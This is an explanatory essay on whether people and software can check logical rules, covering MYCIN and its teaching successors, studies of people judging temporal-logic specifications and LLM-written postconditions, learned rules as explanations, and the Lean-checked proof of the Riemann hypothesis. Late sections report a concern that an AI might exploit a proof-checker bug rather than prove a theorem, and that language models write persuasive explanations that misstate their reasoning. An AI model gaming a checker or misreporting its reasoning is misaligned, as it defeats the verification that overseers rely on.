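GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, was Clancey's attempt to turn MYCIN into a teaching program. The student plays the physician, asking for facts about a patient and proposing causes, and GUIDON compares each move with MYCIN's handling of the same case. If a student suspects Pseudomonas in a badly burned patient, GUIDON can confirm the guess and cite the rule. For teaching, the team had added background to the rules. The burns rule came with a short note on how bacteria colonise a burn over the first five days, a journal reference and the name of the doctor who wrote the rule. But MYCIN did not use this prewritten text in its reasoning.

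*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes as pivotal a session in which the tutoring program, GUIDON, rejected a student's reasonable guess. The student suggested the bacterium Neisseria meningitidis and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this. MYCIN did have a rule connecting ages 15 to 55 with that organism, but it had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so GUIDON treated the rule as giving no support. The student had reasoned from partial information, as doctors do.

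The rule did not show that the patient's age was the medical evidence and the other conditions were background. Clancey reviewed the rules for other knowledge the rule writers had left unrecorded, and sorted it into structure, strategy and support. The case for these categories rests on close study of the rules and of how physicians explain their reasoning, not on measurements of what GUIDON's students learned.

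### Structure, strategy and support

Structure is the set of categories and relations that connect separate facts. MYCIN's steroids rule and another rule, for patients with a very low white blood cell count, both pointed to E. coli, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella. A student would see two facts to memorise, but a physician sees one pattern, in which weakened defences let bacteria that normally live in the body cause infection. MYCIN didn't record that pattern, or even that E. coli is a bacterium.

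Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next. MYCIN's authors had hidden part of theirs in the order of the clauses, as another rule shows:

IF the infection is meningitis AND only circumstantial evidence is available AND the meningitis is bacterial AND the patient is over 17 AND the patient is an alcoholic, THEN the cause may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)

MYCIN works through a rule's conditions from first to last, so their order matters, even though the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic. About 40 rules open with the same three conditions, so MYCIN checks whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, before it tries to identify the bacterium. This order follows a sensible diagnostic plan, from the general to the specific, but no rule states that plan.

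The age condition is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Being over 17 does not cause pneumococcal infection. Moving the condition to the end of the rule would leave the logic intact, but MYCIN could then ask about alcoholism even when the patient is a young child. Both rules express age in the same form, although the Neisseria rule uses it as evidence and this one uses it as a filter.

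The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes reflects no strategy. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It might therefore ask whether a patient lives in crowded conditions just before it asks about alcohol, only because one rule has a lower number than the other. A faithful explanation of that order would teach a student nothing about medicine.

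Support is the justification for a rule. Clancey's favourite example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. Somebody who knows this also knows to break the rule if tetracycline is the only drug that could save a child's life, but MYCIN had only the prohibition. His second example is an outbreak of meningitis around San Francisco caused by a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. Patients would normally have had to visit the valley to catch it, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules could not cover it.

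The reasons behind the rules were hard to write down because physicians very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. There is also no obvious place for a justification to stop. Explaining the tetracycline rule in full soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied much earlier, once the explanation reaches something familiar, and a false explanation can satisfy them. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited that explanation, but low glucose remains a useful sign.

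The missing knowledge affected maintenance as well as teaching. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. One rule contained a table of separate certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular meningitis across five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid. The expert had based the table on the idea that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests one of the others. A newcomer who saw only the table would not know which numbers could safely be changed. The meanings of terms had also shifted as the rule set grew. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, so the second check could confuse even the maintainers.

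### The repair and its price

Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the system in *NEOMYCIN*, separating these kinds of knowledge. NEOMYCIN has an explicit family tree of diseases, rules for cause and effect, and a separate set of everyday facts to screen out pointless questions. Its strategy consists of metarules, which are rules about how to use the medical knowledge. When two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how they progress, one metarule has the program ask a question that would tell them apart. No metarule mentions a particular disease, so a student can learn the strategy and apply it elsewhere.

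Much of the plan came from recordings of Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. Beckett told students to ask general questions before narrowing down, and to think of serious causes as well as common ones. Because NEOMYCIN stored such advice explicitly, it could answer WHY by giving a question's purpose in the diagnosis, where MYCIN could only have quoted a medical rule. NEOMYCIN also worded some questions better. When it asked whether a patient was a compromised host, it listed examples such as alcoholism and sickle-cell disease.

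The team spent many hours with the original authors working out what their clauses were for. Formalising the strategy was the hardest part of the design. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks and using about 170 relations, which is a lot for a reader to master. The team also tried rewriting the program's interpreter, the part that applies the rules, as rules. Clancey recounts that making the interpreter explicit in this way made the program about ten times slower and the procedure "too obscure to read or maintain", so the team went back to the original interpreter.

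NEOMYCIN also left most of the support problem unaddressed. Clancey concentrated on structure and strategy because they seemed limited enough to capture, and he steered interviews with physicians away from, in the words of the 1986 article, "the bottomless pit of support explanations". Writing the causal steps into the diagnostic rules would not have been a simple solution, because doctors often cannot observe those steps. They infer the route a bacterium took through the body after they have identified it, and reasoning through the whole mechanism every time would make them slow at ordinary cases. The repair therefore made it much easier to see why NEOMYCIN asked a question, but did much less to show why its medical rules were true.

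### Clancey's second thoughts

A decade later, Clancey doubted that written justifications could have served that purpose anyway. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls the support for a rule a design rationale, meaning an account given afterwards of why people built the model as they did. The original plan had treated that support as an objective record of why the rule was correct. People can produce any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale records what went wrong when people used the previous version, so that they can improve the next one.

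The burns note explains the rule and directs a sceptical reader to a study, but it doesn't establish that Pseudomonas is a likely cause of meningitis in burned patients. That still depends on the patients and on the quality of the study's observations. If MYCIN had included the note, the doctor would have had another premise to check.

Clancey also changed his mind about what the rules were. In 1975, as a young researcher, he labelled a printout of them "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he preferred "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know", naming three of the physicians behind the rules. On this view, students need to learn how the representation relates to medical practice, including who made it, what it glosses over and where experts disagree. Whether a system is a "glass box" depends on its users as well as its design.

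With hindsight, Clancey would have started in the medical school with MYCIN itself, before building GUIDON. Students would first have seen cases that MYCIN handled well, then tried to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why it failed. This resembles the tests that Steging and colleagues later ran on their welfare networks, except that the right answers would have come from real patients. The exercise would have tested the premises, and readable rules would have helped because a student who found a failure could have used HOW to find the rule responsible.

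## Experiments on whether people can understand and check logical rules

Clancey found the gaps in MYCIN's rules by studying them closely, with help from the doctors who had written them. Most people who have to check a rule have less time and no author to ask. Experiments since then have found that people are bad at judging whether the rules constraining a robot are safe, but often do well when they only have to apply a short rule that a machine has learned from examples.

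### Rules about time

Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic, to state what a robot must do. The operator G, for "globally", means that something holds at every moment, and F, for "finally", means that it holds at one or more moments. A quiz in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which sequences of colours satisfy "F(Red) and F(Green)". The sequence red, blue, green satisfies it because red and green can appear at different times. If they had to appear together, the formula would be F(Red and Green).

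Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measurements and time limits. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes this formula, which a program had learned from data:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)

φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)

φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The formula is true in two situations. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z does not stay below 1.69 and y is under 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. The behaviour is hard to picture even from this exact translation.

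Formulas like this can serve as specifications, formal statements of what a system must do, and many researchers call them interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but their authors.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults. Each saw a small grid with a blue team, a flag, a home region and sometimes red opponents that never moved. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding red. The screen also showed an STL specification for blue's plans, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose.

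An invented specification shows why this is difficult. Suppose a blue robot starts at home and must obey:

F[0,30](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home) ∧ G[0,30](not next to red)

The formula requires the robot to get to the flag, be at home and stay safe, but it lets the robot lose. The robot is already at home at time 0, which satisfies the middle part, so it can walk to the flag and stay there without breaking any rule. A reader who pictures the robot fetching the flag and coming back may not look for plans that lose. Changing the first two parts to F[0,20](at the flag) and F[21,30](at home) fixes this by requiring the robot to be at home after it has reached the flag.

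Participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. They all learned the notation and practised with feedback before judging 30 specifications, and they earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to get about 50% right.

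The notation was not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy, although participants liked the English version best. The length of a specification made no significant difference either, but the longest had only 49 symbols.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse kind of error for anyone relying on a human check, because it lets unsafe specifications through. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found one.

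People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the scores of the 13 people who knew the field well varied widely. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence was no guide to whether the specification was safe. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right.

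### Showing your work

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people had just not been trying hard enough. It used active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. In its simpler game, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The only answers were now valid and invalid, so guessing would give 50%.

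Of the 55 participants, 17 judged ten specifications by looking at them. Another 34 had to draw paths on the grid before judging. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three paths that obeyed it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For 16 of these 34, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. The remaining four participants explained their reasoning aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately.

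| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that people had improved, because the game was different and participants had fewer answers to choose from.

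The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, about a third of the paths broke the specification, some by a single time step and others by ignoring whole parts of it. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed a losing path that the rules allowed. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples may have fixed people's attention on a few possibilities.

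In the follow-up, accuracy no longer depended significantly on whether the specification was valid. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect, though only seven participants had much of it. The study lasted a single session, whereas studies that show large benefits from active learning often last a semester or more.

### The same mistake among programmers

Kaufman and Murali (2026) also found a lean towards approval, this time with a different kind of rule and people who use it at work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, they asked 86 Python programmers to judge postconditions written by language models. Postconditions are statements that must be true after a piece of code has run.

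One of their examples concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's postcondition requires that, if the function answers yes, the list contains two *different* numbers that close together. This looks right but fails on the list 2, 2. The two entries are zero apart, so the function correctly answers yes, but checking the postcondition gives an error because the list has no two different numbers.

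The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident about both. Comments in plain English gave no overall benefit. Comments that did not match the postcondition made programmers less accurate than matching comments did, and more confident than having no comment.

### Rules that a machine has learned

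In all of these experiments, people had to find what was wrong with a rule. Another group of researchers has asked whether people can learn something useful from one. Their standard comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the data. The rule-learning program that found the asthma rule was a strong learner, since it produced rules that people could read. To be ultra-strong, it would also have needed doctors to perform better after reading them.

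Comprehensibility can therefore be measured. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also argues that the test of an explanation is whether people can use it correctly, because language models can write persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached their conclusions.

Most of the experiments use inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. Suppose a user tells a program that Jake is the father of Alice and John, Alice is the mother of Ted, and John is the father of Harry. The user also tells it that an unknown relation, p, holds between Jake and Ted and between Jake and Harry (positive examples), but not between Jake and Alice (a negative example). The program looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and no negative one.

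"X is the father of Y" fails at once, because it would include Jake and Alice. "X is the father of somebody who is the father of Y" gets Harry right but misses Ted, whose link to Jake is his mother. The program could write a separate rule for each of the four combinations of father and mother. It can also invent a relation of its own, here called q, and get by with three:

p(A, C) if q(A, B) and q(B, C)

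q(A, B) if father(A, B)

q(A, B) if mother(A, B)

The relation q covers both fathers and mothers, and p links two people who are two q steps apart. A person soon sees that q is "parent" and p is "grandparent", although the program contains neither word. According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), a survey of the field, such programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language.

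Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language for rules like these, read four programs that each defined a family relationship, p. For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two particular people, and suggested a name for p.

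| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (out of 7) | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly, though it is unclear whether recognising it helped them answer or answering helped them recognise it. Programs were also easier when they used familiar words such as "father" instead of meaningless labels. Ancestor was the hardest relation, even though its program is short, because one of its rules refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. Including "parent" as a relation shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but this helped only slightly, and only in the most difficult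 version of the task.

The second experiment tested Michie's highest grade. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about families. They asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 attempted an answer, and one got it right. The other 21 then averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the four rules that the learning program Metagol had found, they averaged 5.2 on similar questions. Practice might explain some of that gain, but a separate group of 21 who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.3.

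This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and the improvement was large. But the students had a good background in logic, and the program had only four rules. The students also knew the rules were correct, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also do damage. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program worked out how to win from positions that were one, two or three moves from victory. Its rules rely on "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

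- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after the reply you have no pair but are in a position to win in two.

The main comparison used 58 people recruited online who had middling scores on a first set of questions. Half practised on example positions and were told only which moves were right. The other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. On new questions, the explanations made no difference for one-move wins and helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100). People who had seen the explanations did worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

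Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window, which a rule must fit to be useful. One requirement is that applying the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule doesn't meet this requirement, because it only tells people to do what they would have done anyway.

The other side concerns size. Ai and colleagues treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs, and estimate the number of programs as

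mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of clauses (single rules like the three in the grandparent program), m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p is the number of basic relations and j is the most conditions a clause can have. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the total by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million and seven allow about 34 billion.

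To find people's limit, Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe the strategies behind their moves. Online participants could rarely describe more than two parts of the three-move rule, and students rarely more than four. The full rule has seven clauses, more than either group could usually describe. This suggests that people remembered part of the rule and applied it wrongly.

A limit of two to four clauses is plausible but not well established. Ai and colleagues estimated it from the same experiment it is meant to explain, which included only 13 students. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because adults already knew the game. The limit may also depend on how the material is taught. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and Langer (2022) report that learning one task before another can improve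 understanding, and that explaining an earlier task can help with a later one. People might therefore be able to learn a long rule in pieces.

### Explanations written by language models

Experts wrote the templates that turned learned rules into plain English in these trials, which is slow work. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate the rules instead. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out the most possibilities, ideally half of them. A program learned this strategy as logical rules, and models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the rules into words.

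The trial analysed 144 people. Some learned from practice alone, some also got the models' explanations, and some got short ones written by experts. All then worked on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. Results for the people who had started well suggested that the experts' explanations helped them with circuits and the models' did not, but the researchers chose that comparison afterwards, so it needs repeating. Newer models might also write better explanations than the early-2025 models in this trial.

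Three language models acting as judges, two of which had also written explanations, preferred the longer, more structured explanations to the kind of templates that had worked in earlier trials. Similarly, the capture-the-flag participants preferred English text that did not make them more accurate. Ratings are therefore weak evidence that people understand something, but researchers still rely on them. *SpecSyn* (2026), which generates specifications for real software, uses scores from 17 trained graduate students as evidence that the specifications are readable. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) is more careful, acknowledging that nobody has measured whether its specification language is easier to read than its rival and planning an experiment with programmers who know neither language.

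### Why the results differ

The size of the rules explains less than one might expect. The grandparent program contains 21 relation names and variables in its three-rule version and 36 in its four-rule version, as Muggleton and colleagues count them. The capture-the-flag specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, so some were about as short as programs that students used successfully. Size probably matters when people have to learn and remember a rule, as in the Island Game, or when a rule refers to itself. Clustering and removing details helped people in Saribatur and colleagues' experiment with plants and mushrooms, but shortening a capture-the-flag specification would not by itself reveal the plan that loses.

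The task matters more. A reader can decide whether Jake is Ted's grandparent by finding one person who links them, but approving a specification requires ruling out every losing plan, including ones that nobody has thought of. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman's group in which people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a temporal formula. Those people did better than the capture-the-flag participants, but they had training in the logic and only two answers to choose from. A study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues also describe, is stronger evidence because it compares tasks within one class. Students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time and logical implications 79% of the time, but scored only 63% on incomplete operations.

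People who apply a learned rule are doing one of the four checks, working out what follows from it. The capture-the-flag players had to judge what a whole specification meant, and many thought it guaranteed more than it did. Similarly, a bank customer might be able to apply a lending rule to her own file without noticing which other applicants it would treat absurdly.

Training may help with both tasks, but the usual kind seems to do little to help people find gaps. In the 1990s Rick Vinter studied computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Courses in formal methods mostly teach people to construct specifications. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants,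 whose work involves looking for ways around rules. One participant in their study took a similar approach, saying "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

Software could do some of this searching. In the capture-the-flag game, the researchers had written down what counts as winning, so software could look for a plan that obeys the specification but still loses. Outside a game, people often have not written down everything they want, and software cannot search for plans that violate unstated requirements. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead generate varied plans that only just satisfy the specification and show them to a person. That person would then judge particular plans, which is closer to the tasks that people did well. Nobody has yet tested whether this would catch more of the unsafe specifications.

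## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Software is already better than any person at one of the four checks, confirming that each step follows. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, is an extreme case. Every step in its 17 million lines is valid, but when experts certified it a day after its release, nobody had read it through.

The zeta function turns one complex number into another, and its zeros, the inputs for which the result is zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), thousands of published results assume the hypothesis because it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected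 value.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It came as 175,187 files of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. The files contained no comments and came with a four-page note but no paper. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to publish.

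### How a program checks a proof

Suppose a library defines a number n as even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. Here is a proof that 6 is even, in plain words rather than Lean:

1. 6 = 3 + 3, by calculation.
2. There is a k such that 6 = k + k, from line 1, taking k to be 3.
3. 6 is even, from line 2 and the definition of "even".

Lean has a small trusted program called the kernel, which accepts or rejects each step. For line 1, it adds 3 and 3 and compares the result with 6. For line 2, it puts 3 in place of k and confirms that this gives line 1. For line 3, it looks up "even" and confirms that the definition matches line 2. If line 1 had used 4 + 4, the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. But if somebody had defined "even" as n = k + k + k, the kernel would accept a proof that 9 is even.

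Longer proofs work the same way and can cite theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Many of these are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which has nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. The Riemann proof is about seven times as long as Mathlib.

Formal proofs of this size are new. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had produced in 11 days.

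### The Lean community's four criteria

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, expresses "full confidence" in the proof because it meets four criteria:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps.
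3. The code proves the correct statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

The criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's release. It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails the first criterion: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. Lean still compiles the statement, but the kernel would reject any proof of it.

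A Lean proof may also prove a less important theorem than the reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In the papers without Lean code, the proof itself may be wrong, and a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of them.

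Files this large can be difficult to compile. The Xena post's author ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he would not vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third criterion guards against a standard term being redefined. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could define its own "zeta function" and prove something easy about that instead. Comparing the theorem with a clean copy of the statement rules this out without anyone searching the files.

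### A day of checking

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a series of checks at MIT on the day of the release:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the full proof with nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted after 28 minutes |
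| 21:19 | Check the full proof with con-leche, a formally verified kernel | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with the clean statements | All five match |
| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean, another kernel | All accepted |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis, a restatement of it and three results about related functions. Sutherland also listed the axioms they depend on, which are statements a proof may use without proving them. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. One allows a proof to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the other two concern when things count as equal. If a proof had relied on a hidden assumption, the list would have included a fourth axiom.

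For this proof, the first of the four checks, whether the premises are true, means checking the axioms. Mathematicians have relied on similar assumptions for a century. In the loan example, the premises included the bank's records, and no kernel could have detected an error in those.

The log shows that five files hit lean4lean's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it, and that older copies of two checkers could not process one construction in the proof. Maier reports that some of the slowest runs were still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but he published the exported proof with instructions, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without it.

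### Bugs in the checkers

A contradiction implies every statement, so a single bug that lets a kernel accept a contradiction is enough to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

Lean's kernel had such a bug in July 2026. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 3 gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof, and so did nanoda.

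Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated mistakes. The kernel skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. The week-old copy of nanoda made that check but missed a different kind of error, so both programs accepted the disproof. De Moura, who created Lean, reports that his team had a fix ready an hour after learning of the kernel's bug.

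Lawrence Paulson (2026), the original developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, discusses this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He does not know of any case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

De Moura answers that independent checking still works, since fooling both programs took two different bugs. A colleague at OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. This suggests that a second checker would stop most attempts to exploit a bug in the first. It does not refute Paulson's point about errors in real proofs, because the AI was deliberately looking for these mistakes.

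Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains why the problem became urgent. For years, few serious bugs had turned up in Lean's kernel. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen one do this unasked. But after a short spike of bugs in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants, he decided that Lean needed a checker that was proved never to accept a false statement.

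His first attempt was too slow because it justified each step in set theory while the checker was running. Its successor, con-leche, needs only one proof about the checker itself. Claude wrote both under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

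Readers still have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the compiler, where a bug could make the running program differ from the one in the proof. A second checker, con-ron, reduces the risk from the compiler. It is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the two use the same method, so a compiler bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way. Lean had included both checkers for only five weeks when Alpöge released his proof. Even so, an undetected error in the steps is extremely unlikely, much less likely than in a long proof that only human referees have read.

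### What people still had to read

A checker can't confirm that the theorem it has checked is the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a commentary on it, counts 24 lines for all five theorems, including the axioms. The line that matters most is Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which breaks down into five parts:

| Part of the line | Meaning |
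|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | Take any complex number s. |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If ζ(s), the value of the zeta function at s, is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not one of the trivial zeros, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is different from 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then s has real part ½. |

In the third part, ¬∃ means "there is no" and ℕ is the natural numbers, starting from 0. Setting n to 0, 1 and 2 gives −2, −4 and −6, the first three trivial zeros.

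Each condition has a purpose. Without the one excluding negative even numbers, s = −2 would be a counterexample, because ζ(−2) = 0. The statement would then be false and impossible to prove, so someone would probably have noticed the mistake.

A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. Suppose somebody had typed ℂ instead of ℕ, so that n could be any complex number. Then n = −s/2 − 1 would fit every s, so no s would meet the condition and the theorem would apply to no zeros. A few lines would prove it, and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

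The condition s ≠ 1 shows how a formal definition can differ from the ordinary one. The zeta function has no value at 1 and grows without bound near it. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function takes the value (γ − log 4π)/2 at 1, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577). Artificial Wasteland recounts that the first formal version of the hypothesis left this condition out, until two mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and this can also be proved in Lean.

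This line is about as short as the robot specifications that people wrongly approved in the capture-the-flag experiments. But number theorists had gone over it in public before there was a proof, and it can be tested as well as read. *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn and uses Lean to prove what it excluded, much as Steging and colleagues tested their welfare networks one condition at a time. Maier mentions another test, in which volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement had been far too weak, that derivation should have failed.

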